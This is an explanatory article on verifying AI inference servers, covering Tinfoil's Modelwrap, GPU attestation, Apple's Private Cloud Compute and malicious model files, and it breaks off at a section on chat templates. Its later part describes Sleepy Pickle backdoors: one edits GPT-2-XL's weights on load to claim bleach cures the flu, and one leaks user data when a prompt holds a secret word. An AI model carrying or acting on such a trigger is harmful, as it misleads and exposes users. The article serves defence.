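Tinfoil measured how long Modelwrap takes to pack three models:

| Model | Size | Build time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

Tinfoil processes the two larger models at roughly 0.7 gigabytes per second, spending most of the time writing the file system and computing hashes. It has to do this only once for each version of a model.

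With dm-verity, the model loads more slowly each time a server starts. Tinfoil tested the worst case, a cold cache, where none of the model is in memory and the kernel has to read and check every block. On a fast NVMe drive, this took about 80% longer than the same read without dm-verity. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the server no longer reads them from disk, so dm-verity doesn't slow its responses to requests. Tinfoil expects changes in Linux 6.19 to improve cold-cache reads by roughly 35%, but it had not yet adopted them when it published these figures.

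The vendor ran these benchmarks itself, and there is no published comparison across drives or processors. The main result is still plausible because dm-verity acts only on disk reads. An operator that keeps a server running for weeks would barely notice the delay, but one that starts servers on demand to meet sudden traffic would notice it at every start.

Tinfoil considered two simpler methods. A signature check after the download would happen only once, and the host could then alter the disk before the inference server read it. Building the weights into the VM image would give the same protection as Modelwrap, but each model would need its own image. With Modelwrap, Tinfoil can maintain one VM image and attach a different package of weights for each model.

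### Bringing the GPU into the chain

The processor shields the VM's own memory, but a large model runs mostly in GPU memory. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs therefore have a confidential computing mode. According to Red Hat, the GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory and uses hardware firewalls to block access from the host. The VM encrypts weights and prompts before sending them over the PCIe bus, which connects the processor to the GPU.

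A VM needs evidence that it is talking to a genuine GPU in this mode, because a hostile host could offer it a GPU with altered firmware or with the protection turned off. NVIDIA provides the evidence through GPU attestation:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into the chip. Neither the host nor any software or firmware can read it.
2. The GPU uses this key to sign a report on its firmware and configuration.
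3. A verifier checks the signature and compares the report with a reference integrity manifest, which is NVIDIA's list of reference values.

NVIDIA runs a verification service that checks the GPU's report together with the processor's measurements. Once the VM passes, its owner can send it secrets such as the key to an encrypted model.

On a Tinfoil server, the VM's boot code checks each GPU with an NVIDIA tool called nvattest and aborts the boot if the check fails. The launch measurement covers this boot code, so a client that recognises the measurement can infer that the GPUs passed and doesn't have to examine their reports separately. Tinfoil uses the same reasoning for the weights, measuring the code that performs the check and relying on that code to stop if the check fails.

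According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, GPU attestation verifies the video BIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU, and lets an operator identify NVIDIA's software versions and look for known vulnerabilities. It does not identify the model, because a genuine GPU with approved firmware can hold any weights. NVIDIA supplies the reference values for its firmware, which is proprietary, so customers can't rebuild it from source as they can Tinfoil's VM image.

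The check normally runs once, at startup, and adds no time to each request. Encrypting the traffic between processor and GPU does slow the server while it handles requests. NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 on its HGX B300 system, with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Turning on confidential computing reduced the output per GPU by 1.0% to 7.5%. These are again NVIDIA's own figures, on software it had helped to optimise for this mode.

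### What the client checks

When Tinfoil releases a new version, an automated workflow on GitHub builds the VM image from the configuration file and calculates the measurements that a genuine server should report. The workflow signs the result and records it in the transparency log of Sigstore, a public software-signing service that the Linux Foundation manages.

The log records what GitHub built, but a log entry alone doesn't show that the program matches the published source. Tinfoil makes the VM image reproducible so that an auditor can rebuild it and compare its measurement with the log. Rebuilding on every connection would take too long, so ordinary clients rely on the log.

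Checking that the source code works correctly requires an audit. For example, the security firm zkSecurity audited dstack, a comparable system for confidential VMs. It examined whether builds were reproducible, whether the measurements captured the right events at the right time, how dm-verity contributed to the boot, and what a malicious host operator could exploit.

Tinfoil's client software carries out its own checks before it sends a prompt:

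1. It verifies the signatures on the release and makes sure that the release comes from the expected GitHub repository.
2. It fetches the server's attestation report and verifies the signature through a chain of certificates, which ends at the processor maker's root certificate.
3. It compares the measurement in the report with the one in the release, and stops if they differ.
4. It opens an encrypted connection and checks that the server's public key is the one in the report.

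The last check prevents a relay attack. Without it, the host could forward a genuine VM's report but accept the customer's connection itself and read the prompts. The VM generates its key pair at startup, keeps the private key in protected memory and includes the public key in the report. A host that substitutes its own key therefore fails the check.

Browsers don't let a web page inspect the connection's key, so for browser clients Tinfoil encrypts the body of each request with another key from the attestation report and leaves the HTTP headers readable for routing. Clients may download the certificates and release data through Tinfoil's caching servers. These servers can withhold data but can't forge it, because the client verifies every signature itself.

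Tinfoil has a beta defence against rollback. The client requires a "freshness witness" for the release, which by default can be at most seven days old. A client can also require one exact version or the exact hash of the release. If it specifies only the repository, it accepts any release with a current witness, even if a newer release exists.

### How the router admits model servers

Customers of Tinfoil's inference service usually connect to a router rather than directly to the server that runs the model. The router runs in its own confidential VM, reads each request and forwards it to a suitable model server. The client verifies the router, and the router has to verify the model servers on the client's behalf.

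The router contains a fixed list that assigns a GitHub repository to each model. Tinfoil compiles this list into the router's program, so the router's launch measurement covers it. Another Tinfoil system, outside the confidential VMs, supplies the addresses of available servers but can't change the list.

For each server on offer, the router performs these steps:

1. It fetches the server's attestation report and verifies it against AMD's or Intel's certificates.
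2. It finds the latest release in the model's repository, verifies the signature and the entry in the transparency log, and reads the expected measurement.
3. It compares this with the measurement in the report, and never forwards requests to a server that doesn't match.
4. It records the server's public key from the report and requires that key for every request it forwards.

The router repeats the checks periodically and whenever a server's key changes. If a server's attestation expires, the router stops using it.

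The list determines the repository but not the release. If Tinfoil publishes a new release of a model's repository with different weights, the router will accept servers that run it. The router's own measurement will stay the same, so a client that checks only the router wouldn't notice the change. Tinfoil promises in its blog post that clients can verify the weights on each request, but customers who go through the router can do so only indirectly.

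A careful customer can get more evidence from the router, which publishes a list of the servers it has admitted, with the release and expected measurement for each model. Each response includes the name of the server that produced it. After verifying the router, the customer can read the list over the same protected connection, look up the release on GitHub and find the root hash in the release's configuration file. The customer may not be able to connect to the model server directly, because Tinfoil restricts incoming connections. The customer should also name a model in each request, because the "auto" setting lets the router choose one.

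### BlindLlama's recorded hash

BlindLlama, an earlier system for private inference, used a TPM to identify the weights. Its boot process recorded the usual hashes of firmware, bootloader and system files in the TPM's registers. BlindLlama's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)* explains that the server then added hashes of the inference server's code, the model weights and the certificate for encrypted connections. The TPM signed the register values, and the client checked the signing key, the signature and the individual hashes before connecting.

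For firmware and other parts that rarely change, the client compared the register with a fixed reference value. For the inference server and other application data, it recalculated the register's value from an event log, as in the IBM work on measured boot.

BlindLlama extends measured boot to the weights, while Modelwrap is closer to verified boot. BlindLlama's register could show which weights the server had hashed, but the server had to make sure it then used the same bytes. Modelwrap uses dm-verity, which has the kernel check the data on every read, so the inference server doesn't need to ensure this itself.

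BlindLlama's approach makes changing models easier. The server records the hash after it has booted, so a new model needs a new reference value but doesn't change the boot measurements. With Modelwrap, updating the weights requires a new root hash, configuration file, release and launch measurement.

BlindLlama also depended on a different root of trust, the TPM. Cloud providers usually offer virtual TPMs, so the customer had to trust the cloud provider, though they were protected from BlindLlama's own administrators. BlindLlama warned that Microsoft's Azure cloud didn't yet supply a signed endorsement of the TPM's key. Without one, a client could verify that a particular key had signed the hashes but had no proof from Azure that the key belonged to a real Azure TPM.

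### What Tinfoil's measurement leaves out

dm-verity protects the weights on their way from the disk. After that, their integrity depends on the processor and the GPU, and Tinfoil acknowledges that attackers with physical access can defeat such hardware. It describes these attacks as requiring significant resources, whereas Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes an account of one of them, TEE.fail, that calls it low-cost. The host can also observe patterns of disk access.

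Tinfoil's closed-source software, including billing and account management, runs outside the confidential VMs. According to Tinfoil, the router sends these programs details such as the customer's API key, the model and the number of tokens, but not the prompt or the answer. Customers can check this against the router's public source code.

Storage that the server can write to is harder to protect. By default, Tinfoil's containers keep their files in memory and lose them at every deployment or update. Customers can add encrypted persistent volumes, which Tinfoil still labels as beta, and unlock them with a key they hold themselves. The volumes' integrity check detects altered data but not replay. The host can put back an older copy of the whole disk, or of some of its sectors, and the old data will pass the check because it was once genuine.

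Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) describe this as a general weakness of confidential VMs, which don't protect applications when a host returns their disks to an earlier state. The weight volume avoids the problem because it never changes. Its root hash is part of the launch configuration, so blocks from an older version of the model fail the check. A writable volume changes with every write, so a root hash fixed at launch would not match its later contents.

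This affects models as well as customer records, because Tinfoil suggests using the volumes for fine-tuning checkpoints, which are weights saved during further training. If a customer's server loads its weights from a checkpoint, the host could restore an older version and the server would load it without an error. The attestation report wouldn't show the switch, because the launch measurement doesn't include the contents of persistent volumes.

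## Apple's Private Cloud Compute, on its own chips and on Google's servers

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's service that runs AI models for iPhones, iPads and Macs. If a request is too demanding for the device's own model, the device sends it to a PCC server, which Apple calls a node. Apple launched PCC in 2024 on servers built around its own chips, and in June 2026 it announced an extension to Google Cloud.

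Tinfoil's customers usually rely on a router to check the model servers. An Apple device checks the nodes itself and encrypts each request so that only nodes that pass can read it. Apple also designs the chips, the operating system and the device that does the checking, so it can enforce stricter rules than Tinfoil. But when the nodes run on Apple's own chips, nearly every check depends on Apple.

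### From the boot ROM to the trust cache

PCC nodes have the same security hardware as iPhones. Startup begins with the boot ROM, unchangeable code that Apple builds into the chip and that serves as the root of trust. According to Apple's platform security guide (2024), the chip then loads only operating system software that Apple trusts. Apple calls this Secure Boot, but it is a different mechanism from the UEFI feature of the same name.

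The chip also contains the Secure Enclave, an isolated processor that protects the node's keys. Its own boot ROM checks the hash and signature of its operating system, and if the signature is bad, the Secure Enclave can't be used until the next restart. On recent chips, a component called the Boot Monitor updates a running hash each time new code becomes executable in the Secure Enclave, much like the TPM's extend rule. The chip ties some keys to the final hash, so a different operating system can't use them.

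Apple signs manifests in the Image4 format. Each manifest lists the hashes of approved software and can be restricted to a single machine. Apple's PCC security guide has an appendix on constructing a release from such a manifest, according to the table of contents archived by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. Apple presumably removes the machine-specific details so that one public record can cover every node running the same software.

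An administrator can install and run new programs on an ordinary server after it boots, but a PCC node runs only programs whose hashes are on a list called the trust cache. According to Apple's June 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple signs this list and approves it for the specific node, and the Secure Enclave loads it so that it can't be changed afterward. The nodes also have no remote shell or debugging tools. An intruder with a stolen administrator password would therefore be unable to enter commands or run their own programs.

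PCC also forbids programs on the list from writing new machine code into memory and running it. Just-in-time (JIT) compilers do this legitimately, and many machine learning frameworks use them to speed up slow Python code. Apple wrote its own inference software in Swift, which it compiles in advance. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a review published in the week of the announcement, describes this as a good defence against attacks that alter machine learning software while it runs, such as the firm's own Sleepy Pickle. The restriction also means that Apple can't simply install a standard inference server, as Tinfoil does with vLLM.

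### Cryptexes and the last part of the boot

Apple delivers the rest of a node's software in cryptexes, short for "cryptographically sealed extensions". A cryptex is a signed package of code and data that the node attaches to its file system during startup. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a report by a security company that tested PCC, describes how a node installs them:

1. A program called `darwin-init` starts before any other ordinary program, with full administrator rights, and fetches the node's configuration.
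2. It downloads and unpacks the cryptexes that the configuration names.
3. It ties each cryptex to this particular node and installs them one at a time. If one fails to install, the node hangs without starting its services.
4. It restarts the node's programs, but not the chip, and the services that answer requests come up.

A server that fails a check therefore stays out of service until someone intervenes, but Apple has a large fleet and can send requests to other nodes in the meantime.

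### Which nodes a device accepts

Before sending a request, the device has to find nodes it can trust:

1. It asks a load balancer, which returns a small set of nodes that are likely to be free. The load balancer has no information that identifies the user.
2. The device checks each node's certificate. Apple issues the certificate after inspecting the server, for keys that depend on a secret unique to that chip.
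3. It compares the node's attested measurements with the releases in PCC's public transparency log.
4. It encrypts the key to the request separately for each node that matches, and for no others.

A node running unlogged software might receive the request but couldn't decrypt it. For the same reason, Apple's own engineers couldn't use a special build to spy on one customer without logging that build.

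The load balancer has no information about who sent a request, so it can't route a particular person's requests to a particular node. A relay run by another company also hides the device's IP address. An attacker who took over one node could read only a small share of requests and couldn't choose whose.

Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it. This means a device can accept a release before outside researchers can download it. The log entry commits Apple to the exact bytes, so a malicious build would leave permanent evidence, but researchers might not discover the problem until the build had handled requests for weeks.

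Much of this depends on code in the device. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues reverse-engineered that code on a Mac mini and an iPhone 16 in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026). They confirmed that both use the PCC protocol and identified the background program that validates a node's attestation. Their experiments concerned access tokens and the model's answers, so they don't show what a device does when offered an unlogged node.

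### Weights and adapters

Apple said in its 2024 announcement that model assets on a node have the same integrity protection as the Signed System Volume, which protects operating system files and works much like dm-verity. If someone changed part of a weights file on a node's disk, reading that part should fail.

The packaging is easier to observe on a Mac. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025) examined a Mac's system log and found 23 cryptexes, mainly for Apple Intelligence. The Mac validated each one against a signed manifest, then attached it to the file system. PCC may well package its weights the same way, since its cryptexes can hold data as well as code, but a Mac's log can't confirm this.

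Apple also uses adapters. Trail of Bits' *Understanding Apple’s On-Device and Server Foundation Models release* (2024) explains that each adapter on Apple's devices makes the model better at one task and worse at others. Dittmar and colleagues found that a PCC request specifies a model, an adapter and a tokenizer. An outsider would need the hashes of both the base model and the adapter to know exactly which weights produced an answer.

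In its 2024 announcement, Apple committed to logging measurements of "all code running on PCC" and to publishing the operating system, applications and relevant executables, but it made no such promise for the weights. Researchers can run PCC's software on a Mac, but Apple offers them only "demonstration models" to run on it, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (October 2024). Dittmar and colleagues also report that the production models are not openly accessible.

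An outsider can therefore study the software meant to protect the weights, but has to trust Apple about which weights it protects. Tinfoil's customers are better off even with a private model, because they can at least see when its root hash changes.

### Looking for a model change from outside

An outsider who has no hash to compare can still send the same questions at different times and compare the answers. Dittmar and colleagues did this as part of a wider test. PCC has no public interface for developers, so the researchers disabled security protections on a research Mac and sent requests directly to the background program that handles PCC. Their chat program sent each question without the earlier questions and answers.

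They ran two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, from December 2025 to early March 2026. To check whether Apple had changed the model during that time, they repeated selected requests and got the same results. They concluded that it had not, even though Apple and Google had announced a new model in January 2026. This fits Apple's timetable, because Apple did not present the new generation until June.

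Repeating questions gives weaker evidence than checking a hash. Suppose Apple had replaced the weights with a slightly compressed copy that answered 1 question in 100 differently. Repeating 50 questions would miss the change about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). A small change that affected only certain prompts would be even harder to find. The method detects a switch to a completely different model more reliably, because that would probably change many answers.

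When the researchers showed the model five worked examples before each MMLU question, as Apple had in 2024, it scored noticeably below Apple's published result. When they asked it to reason step by step instead, it scored between Apple's 2024 and 2025 results. One possible explanation is that PCC runs a slightly different, perhaps optimised, version of the model Apple tested. The researchers thought differences in configuration and setup mattered more, but nobody outside Apple can compare the weights to check.

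Apple also limits how many requests one device can make. The researchers found that a long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests before a daily limit applied, so they had to collect tokens from several devices. Anyone monitoring the model continuously from outside would face the same limit.

The study also found that the running service differs from PCC's published source code. The source includes a check on the long-lived token's signature, but nodes accepted tokens after the researchers had overwritten the signature with zeros. The immediate risk is small because an attacker would still need a valid one-time token to make a request, although these tokens worked between two and five times. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks. Reading the source code therefore isn't enough to establish how a node behaves, because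 a setting may switch off a check.

### Approved software with altered settings

Sentry found a more serious problem in the boot process. When `darwin-init` unpacked a downloaded archive, it did not confine the files to the intended folder. An attacker in a privileged position on the network could use a crafted archive to make the node write files elsewhere on its disk, with full administrator rights.

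*Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private* (Belfiore, 2026) identifies the researcher as Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of Sentry. Selmanaj used the flaw to change a logging configuration without changing the approved programs, and the node then sent its telemetry to a server he controlled. The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Could Let Attackers Write Files as Root* (2026) lists token counts, timing and workload identifiers among the exposed details, but not the full text of prompts.

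On a PCC node, the Secure Enclave chooses new encryption keys for the writable storage whenever it restarts, which makes leftover files unreadable. The restart after the cryptexes are in place affects only the node's programs and doesn't trigger this defence, so the altered file was still there when the services started.

Selmanaj tested the attack in Apple's research environment, which runs PCC software in a virtual machine with an adapted kernel and boot process. There is no public evidence that anyone used the attack against a production node. Apple fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3 and paid him $150,000, the highest reward it offers for obtaining user data from a privileged network position. Its maximum reward for running unattested code on a node is $100,000.

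### Trail of Bits' questions from 2024

Trail of Bits reviewed PCC in 2024, before Apple had released any of the code. The company praised the design's conventional security but raised several doubts, some of which Apple has since addressed. One doubt concerned LeftoverLocals, a GPU flaw that lets an attacker read another user's model output if both run programs on the same chip. The flaw still affected some Apple chips at the time.

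| Concern in 2024 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Nobody knew how much code Apple would release | Apple published a security guide, a research environment and the source of some components |
| Nobody knew which fields the logs contained | Apple released the source of the program that filters them |
| Apple might train models on requests | Apple still promises to use requests only to answer them; Dittmar and colleagues found that answers did not depend on earlier requests |
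| Apple's GPUs might leak data between users | Apple's later posts on PCC don't discuss LeftoverLocals; the servers at Google use NVIDIA GPUs, which it did not affect |
| Apple controls the attestation keys | This remains true on Apple's chips; the servers at Google also rely on other companies' hardware |

Testing a model's answers can only partly show whether requests are used for training. If the answers don't depend on earlier requests, the model has not learned from them yet, but the test can't show whether the server has kept them for later.

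Researchers also still can't rebuild PCC's programs from source. Dittmar and colleagues criticise the lack of reproducible builds and note that the binaries lack symbols, the names that make compiled code easier to follow. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post about the move to Google, argues that outsiders therefore can't confirm that nodes run the published source. That is correct, but the log commits Apple to particular binaries, which researchers can download and examine. Examining binaries is slower than reading source, and a deliberate backdoor would be easier to hide in them.

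The ownership of the attestation keys is harder to resolve. On Apple's own servers, Apple makes the chip, signs the software and certifies the keys that vouch for it. The log would expose a dishonest release, but it offers no protection if Apple certifies a false key. Apple tries to reduce this risk by photographing a server's components at high resolution before sealing the case, then checking the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over preparing nodes for service. Apple (2026) published the latest report, which covers May 2025 to April 2026, before Apple announced the move to Google.

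### PCC on Google Cloud

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, explains that the most demanding requests, including complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses tools, will run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple keeps its own PCC servers running alongside them. The main parts of the new platform are:

- **Intel TDX**, which runs the PCC software in confidential VMs.
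- **NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs** in confidential computing mode, which attest to their own firmware as Tinfoil's do.
- **Titan**, a security chip of Google's own design. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, describe it as a hardware root of trust that helps protect the server's boot process.

Attestation of a typical confidential VM doesn't measure the host's software. Apple wants the host measured too, from its firmware to its operating system, because a hostile host may still learn something through side channels such as timing or memory access patterns. If the host can run only known software, an insider at Google has less opportunity to run such an attack. Google and Apple built an open-source host stack for this purpose, so outsiders can inspect it. *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), Converge Digest's report on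 an Apple keynote, confirms that attestation covers both the host and the VM.

Apple also uses a dedicated process to read the incoming network data for each request, and keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential VM that is closed to outside input. A bug in the request-reading code would therefore not directly expose the keys to an attacker. PCC restarts the shared inference software frequently, which limits how long an intruder could stay in it.

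Apple keeps control of the software in the extension. Its devices trust only PCC software that Apple has approved, so iPhones won't accept a model server that Google substitutes.

#### The hardware ledger

Apple can't inspect every server at Google the way it inspects its own during manufacture. It therefore keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware that belongs to PCC.

Such a ledger can close a gap in ordinary attestation. A report from Intel's hardware can prove that a genuine Intel processor signed it, but not where that processor is. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key and use the key to impersonate a PCC node. A verifier with access to the ledger can reject the report because the server isn't listed. The ledger also makes it harder to add a doctored machine to the fleet secretly, because nobody can delete the record of the addition without detection. It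 can't reveal later tampering with a listed server. Apple doesn't explain in its post who consults the ledger or how often.

#### Why Apple wants two roots of trust

For components that could leak users' data if an attacker took them over, Apple requires software attestation that starts from at least two roots of trust, made by independent vendors. The second root protects users if the first fails.

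If a device relied on Intel's root alone, an attacker who extracted the attestation key from an Intel processor in the fleet could sign a report listing the approved software while the server ran a program that copies prompts. The device would accept the report because the signature is genuine and the server is in the ledger. If Google's Titan chip must also attest to the software, the attacker has to defeat that chip too. Relying on Titan alone would be no better, because Google both makes Titan and operates the servers, so users would have to trust the company that PCC is supposed to keep away from their data.

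This pairing is only an example, since Apple hasn't said which vendors vouch for which components. The benefit depends on how independent the two roots are. If each had a 1% chance of failing in a given year and the failures were unrelated, the chance that both failed would be 0.01%. But both chips may be in the same server, and a person with physical access to one may be able to reach the other.

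Two roots of trust don't help when the approved software is at fault. Both would correctly report the version of `darwin-init` that contained Sentry's flaw. They also don't prevent Apple from approving a harmful release.

#### What has arrived so far

Apple wrote in June that the Google servers would move gradually towards the full set of these protections during a summer preview. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) repeated this schedule, while MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) described the system as "not fully implemented". In July, InfoQ (2026) still called it a preview and reported that Apple had not disclosed which Google regions were involved.

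The preview period has passed, but Apple does not appear to have announced that every protection is in place. It had also planned to add details of the Google servers to the security guide later in 2026. ConductAtlas recorded no change to the guide between mid-August and 21 October, though its automated captures could miss a change to a single chapter.

Apple's June post omits some of the most important rules in the original design. It keeps the general requirement that nobody can gain privileged access while a node is running, but it doesn't mention a trust cache or a ban on JIT compilation for the Google servers, and it doesn't explain how those servers check the weights. Apple has promised to publish the binaries and to let researchers use live nodes in a research mode, which would let outsiders test these points directly.

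## Code that enters after boot through model files, loaders and plugins

In February 2024, the software security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* closely examines one of them, a model saved with PyTorch, a popular library for building and running AI models. Loading the file gave whoever ran a remote server a shell on the machine, which let them run commands there.

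This may have been an experiment. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and the page for a near-identical model warned people not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy machine to the attacker's server, but no commands arrived before the connection ended a day later. JFrog concluded that most such code on the site came from researchers and bug hunters. Rapid7, another security company, describes PyTorch models, also on Hugging Face, that look more like real attacks. When loaded, they downloaded malware for controlling the machine remotely.

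Suppose an operator copies one of these files to a server that passes every check described so far. The firmware accepts the bootloader, the kernel accepts the GPU driver, and the launch measurement matches its reference value. If the operator packed the file with a tool like Tinfoil's Modelwrap, the root hash also matches, so dm-verity lets the malicious code through. IMA appraisal would also accept the file if the operator had signed it. When the inference server loads the model, the code runs with the server's full privileges and can read prompts and weights. A confidential VM doesn't prevent this, because the code runs inside the protected memory. Loading the code doesn't change the launch measurement, so a client that checks it won't detect the code.

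A firewall that blocks outgoing connections would have stopped the shell, but the code would still have run and could have changed the model's answers.

### Why pickle files can run code and safetensors files can't

PyTorch traditionally saves models with pickle, Python's built-in method for turning objects in memory into a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out one by one. Most instructions are harmless, such as those that create a list or add a number to it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three sensitive kinds: those that import a Python function or class by name, those that call it, and those that change an existing object.

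Ordinary models need pickle instructions that import and call functions. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library that rebuilds its weights by calling a function that reads them from a file. The pickle file names the function, and the interpreter imports and calls it. By default, nothing checks the name, so the interpreter will call any function that Python can import, including one that runs system commands.

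The operating system's kernel treats a pickle file as mere data that Python reads, like the scripts that IBM's measurement system had trouble with. Checking programs against an approved list, such as Apple's trust cache, also misses code inside a pickle file if the list includes Python.

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file has a header that gives the name, number format, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the loader only has to copy numbers into memory. The weights may still contain a backdoor, and a crafted file could in principle exploit a bug in the loader. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has undergone independent security audits.

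Model files that are not labelled as pickle can also carry code. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists eight common ways to save a model in Python that can let an attacker inject code, including those of PyTorch and NumPy. Models for Keras, another popular library, can contain code in a Lambda layer. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, 95% of the models that JFrog flagged used PyTorch and the rest used Keras.

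A server can keep code from entering through model files by accepting only data-only formats such as safetensors. It has to refuse all other formats because many repositories keep an old pickle file next to the safetensors version. Converting a pickle file usually means loading it once, so the operator should convert it on an isolated machine.

### How many models still use pickle

In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Repositories that offered only pickle accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month.

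Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The most popular of these files, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. The difference from the earlier figure of 44.9% does not establish a fall over time, because the earlier sample also included older repositories. The two figures are consistent, though, with new models using pickle less often while old ones stay in circulation.

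### Lists of permitted code, and scanners

An operator who can't avoid pickle can use a loader that lets a file call only the functions on a fixed list. PyTorch's weights-only unpickler works this way and has been the default since version 2.6. However, some legitimate models need functions that aren't on the list. Kellas and colleagues describe how flair, a text-analysis library, turns the restricted loader off so that its own models will load. An operator who relies on PyTorch's default may therefore not have this protection.

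PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, analyses each library's source code to produce a separate list of permitted functions for that library. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests. An attacker can still try to do harm by combining permitted functions, but this is considerably harder.

Scanners inspect a model file before anyone loads it. Hugging Face uses one called PickleScan and marks suspicious files as unsafe, but JFrog found that people could still download them. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, tracks how a file uses each function instead of relying on the function's name.

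| Tool | When it checks | Ordinary models it refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's restricted loader | During loading | At least one model in 219 of 1,426 repositories (15.4%) |
| PickleBall | During loading | 51 of 252 models (20.2%) |
| PickleScan | Before loading | 177 of 706 models (25.1%) |
| DITTO | Before loading | 0.7% of 959 models |

The tools were tested on different samples, so the table can't be used to rank them. On PickleBall's own test set, for instance, PyTorch's loader accepted 22% fewer harmless models than PickleBall did. DITTO also missed none of 92 malicious models, but its developers assembled that test set themselves.

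People who see many false alarms learn to click past the warning, but missed files are worse. Qin and colleagues tested three older scanners on files in which PyTorch finds the pickle instructions but a scanner looks in the wrong place, and none of the three could scan them. A restricted loader doesn't have this weakness because it checks the same instructions it is about to execute. A scanner is still useful earlier, when an operator decides whether to approve and sign a file.

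### Sleepy Pickle and weights that change while loading

Malicious code in a pickle file can alter the model as well as attack the machine. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) demonstrates this with a technique called Sleepy Pickle, in which code runs as the model loads and changes the weights in memory, leaving no trace on disk.

In one test, Trail of Bits added code to a model file that changed a small part of GPT-2-XL's weights. The model then claimed that drinking bleach cures the flu, while the rest of its knowledge stayed intact. Such code can add less than 0.1% to the size of the file. It checked the machine's time zone before acting, so someone testing the model in another time zone might notice nothing. In another test, the code left the weights unchanged but replaced one of the model's functions. The new function recorded users' data and returned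 it to anyone who included a secret word in a prompt.

dm-verity can't prevent this, because the change comes after the data has left the disk. Trail of Bits claims that no static comparison can detect the change. This is true of the weights stored in the file, which are genuine. But the added code changes the hash of the whole file, so an operator who has the publisher's original hash would notice.

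That comparison fails if the code arrives in a different file. Trail of Bits points out that the malicious file doesn't have to contain a model, since any pickle file can corrupt a model that the same program loads. An operator might keep the weights in safetensors, with a correct root hash, but also load a small pickle file that prepares the input. Every block of the weights would pass its check, but the weights in GPU memory could still be wrong. The rule against pickle therefore has to apply to every file the inference server loads.

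Hashing the weights again once they are in memory helps only if the check runs somewhere the malicious code can't reach.

Trail of Bits also describes a variant called Sticky Pickle, which copies itself into later versions of the model. An operator who fine-tuned an infected model and signed the result could end up signing the malicious code too.

### Python code in the model's repository

Some models come with Python files as well as weights. A new kind of model may need calculations that the standard libraries don't yet include, so its developers publish the code alongside it, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-R1. Hugging Face's transformers library runs such code only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. The code then has the same permissions as any other program the user starts.

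Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Safetensors doesn't protect against this code, which is in a separate file. Siddiq and colleagues also ran several scanners built for model files, including PickleScan, and none flagged anything in the code that runs during loading. These scanners mainly examine saved model files, so a clean result is little evidence that the Python code beside them is safe.

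An attacker might publish an altered copy of a popular model or take over a trusted developer's account. Siddiq and colleagues also consider an attacker who alters the copy that a server has already downloaded. A check at download time would miss this change because it happens later, and the original repository stays clean.

The remedy is to permit only a fixed list of code. An operator can review a specific version, copy it into the measured image and block the server from running any other code from the repository. If the code has to stay in the model's package, a root hash over the whole package protects it along with the weights. Either way, a publisher's later changes have no effect until the operator approves them.

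Leaving `trust_remote_code` off should also block the code, but only if the inference server enforces the setting. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in vLLM from version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0. While determining the model's type, vLLM ran code from the repository without first checking the option. OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source software, confirms that this happened even with the option set to false. A customer could have verified an attested configuration file with the safe setting, and the server would still have run the code. However, the measurement identifies the vLLM version, so a verifier who knows about the flaw can reject the affected versions.

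### Chat templates

A language model reads one continuous text. The chat template, a small program that comes with the model and runs on every request, combines the system's instructions and the user's messages into that text and marks who wrote what. Most templates use a language called Jinja2.

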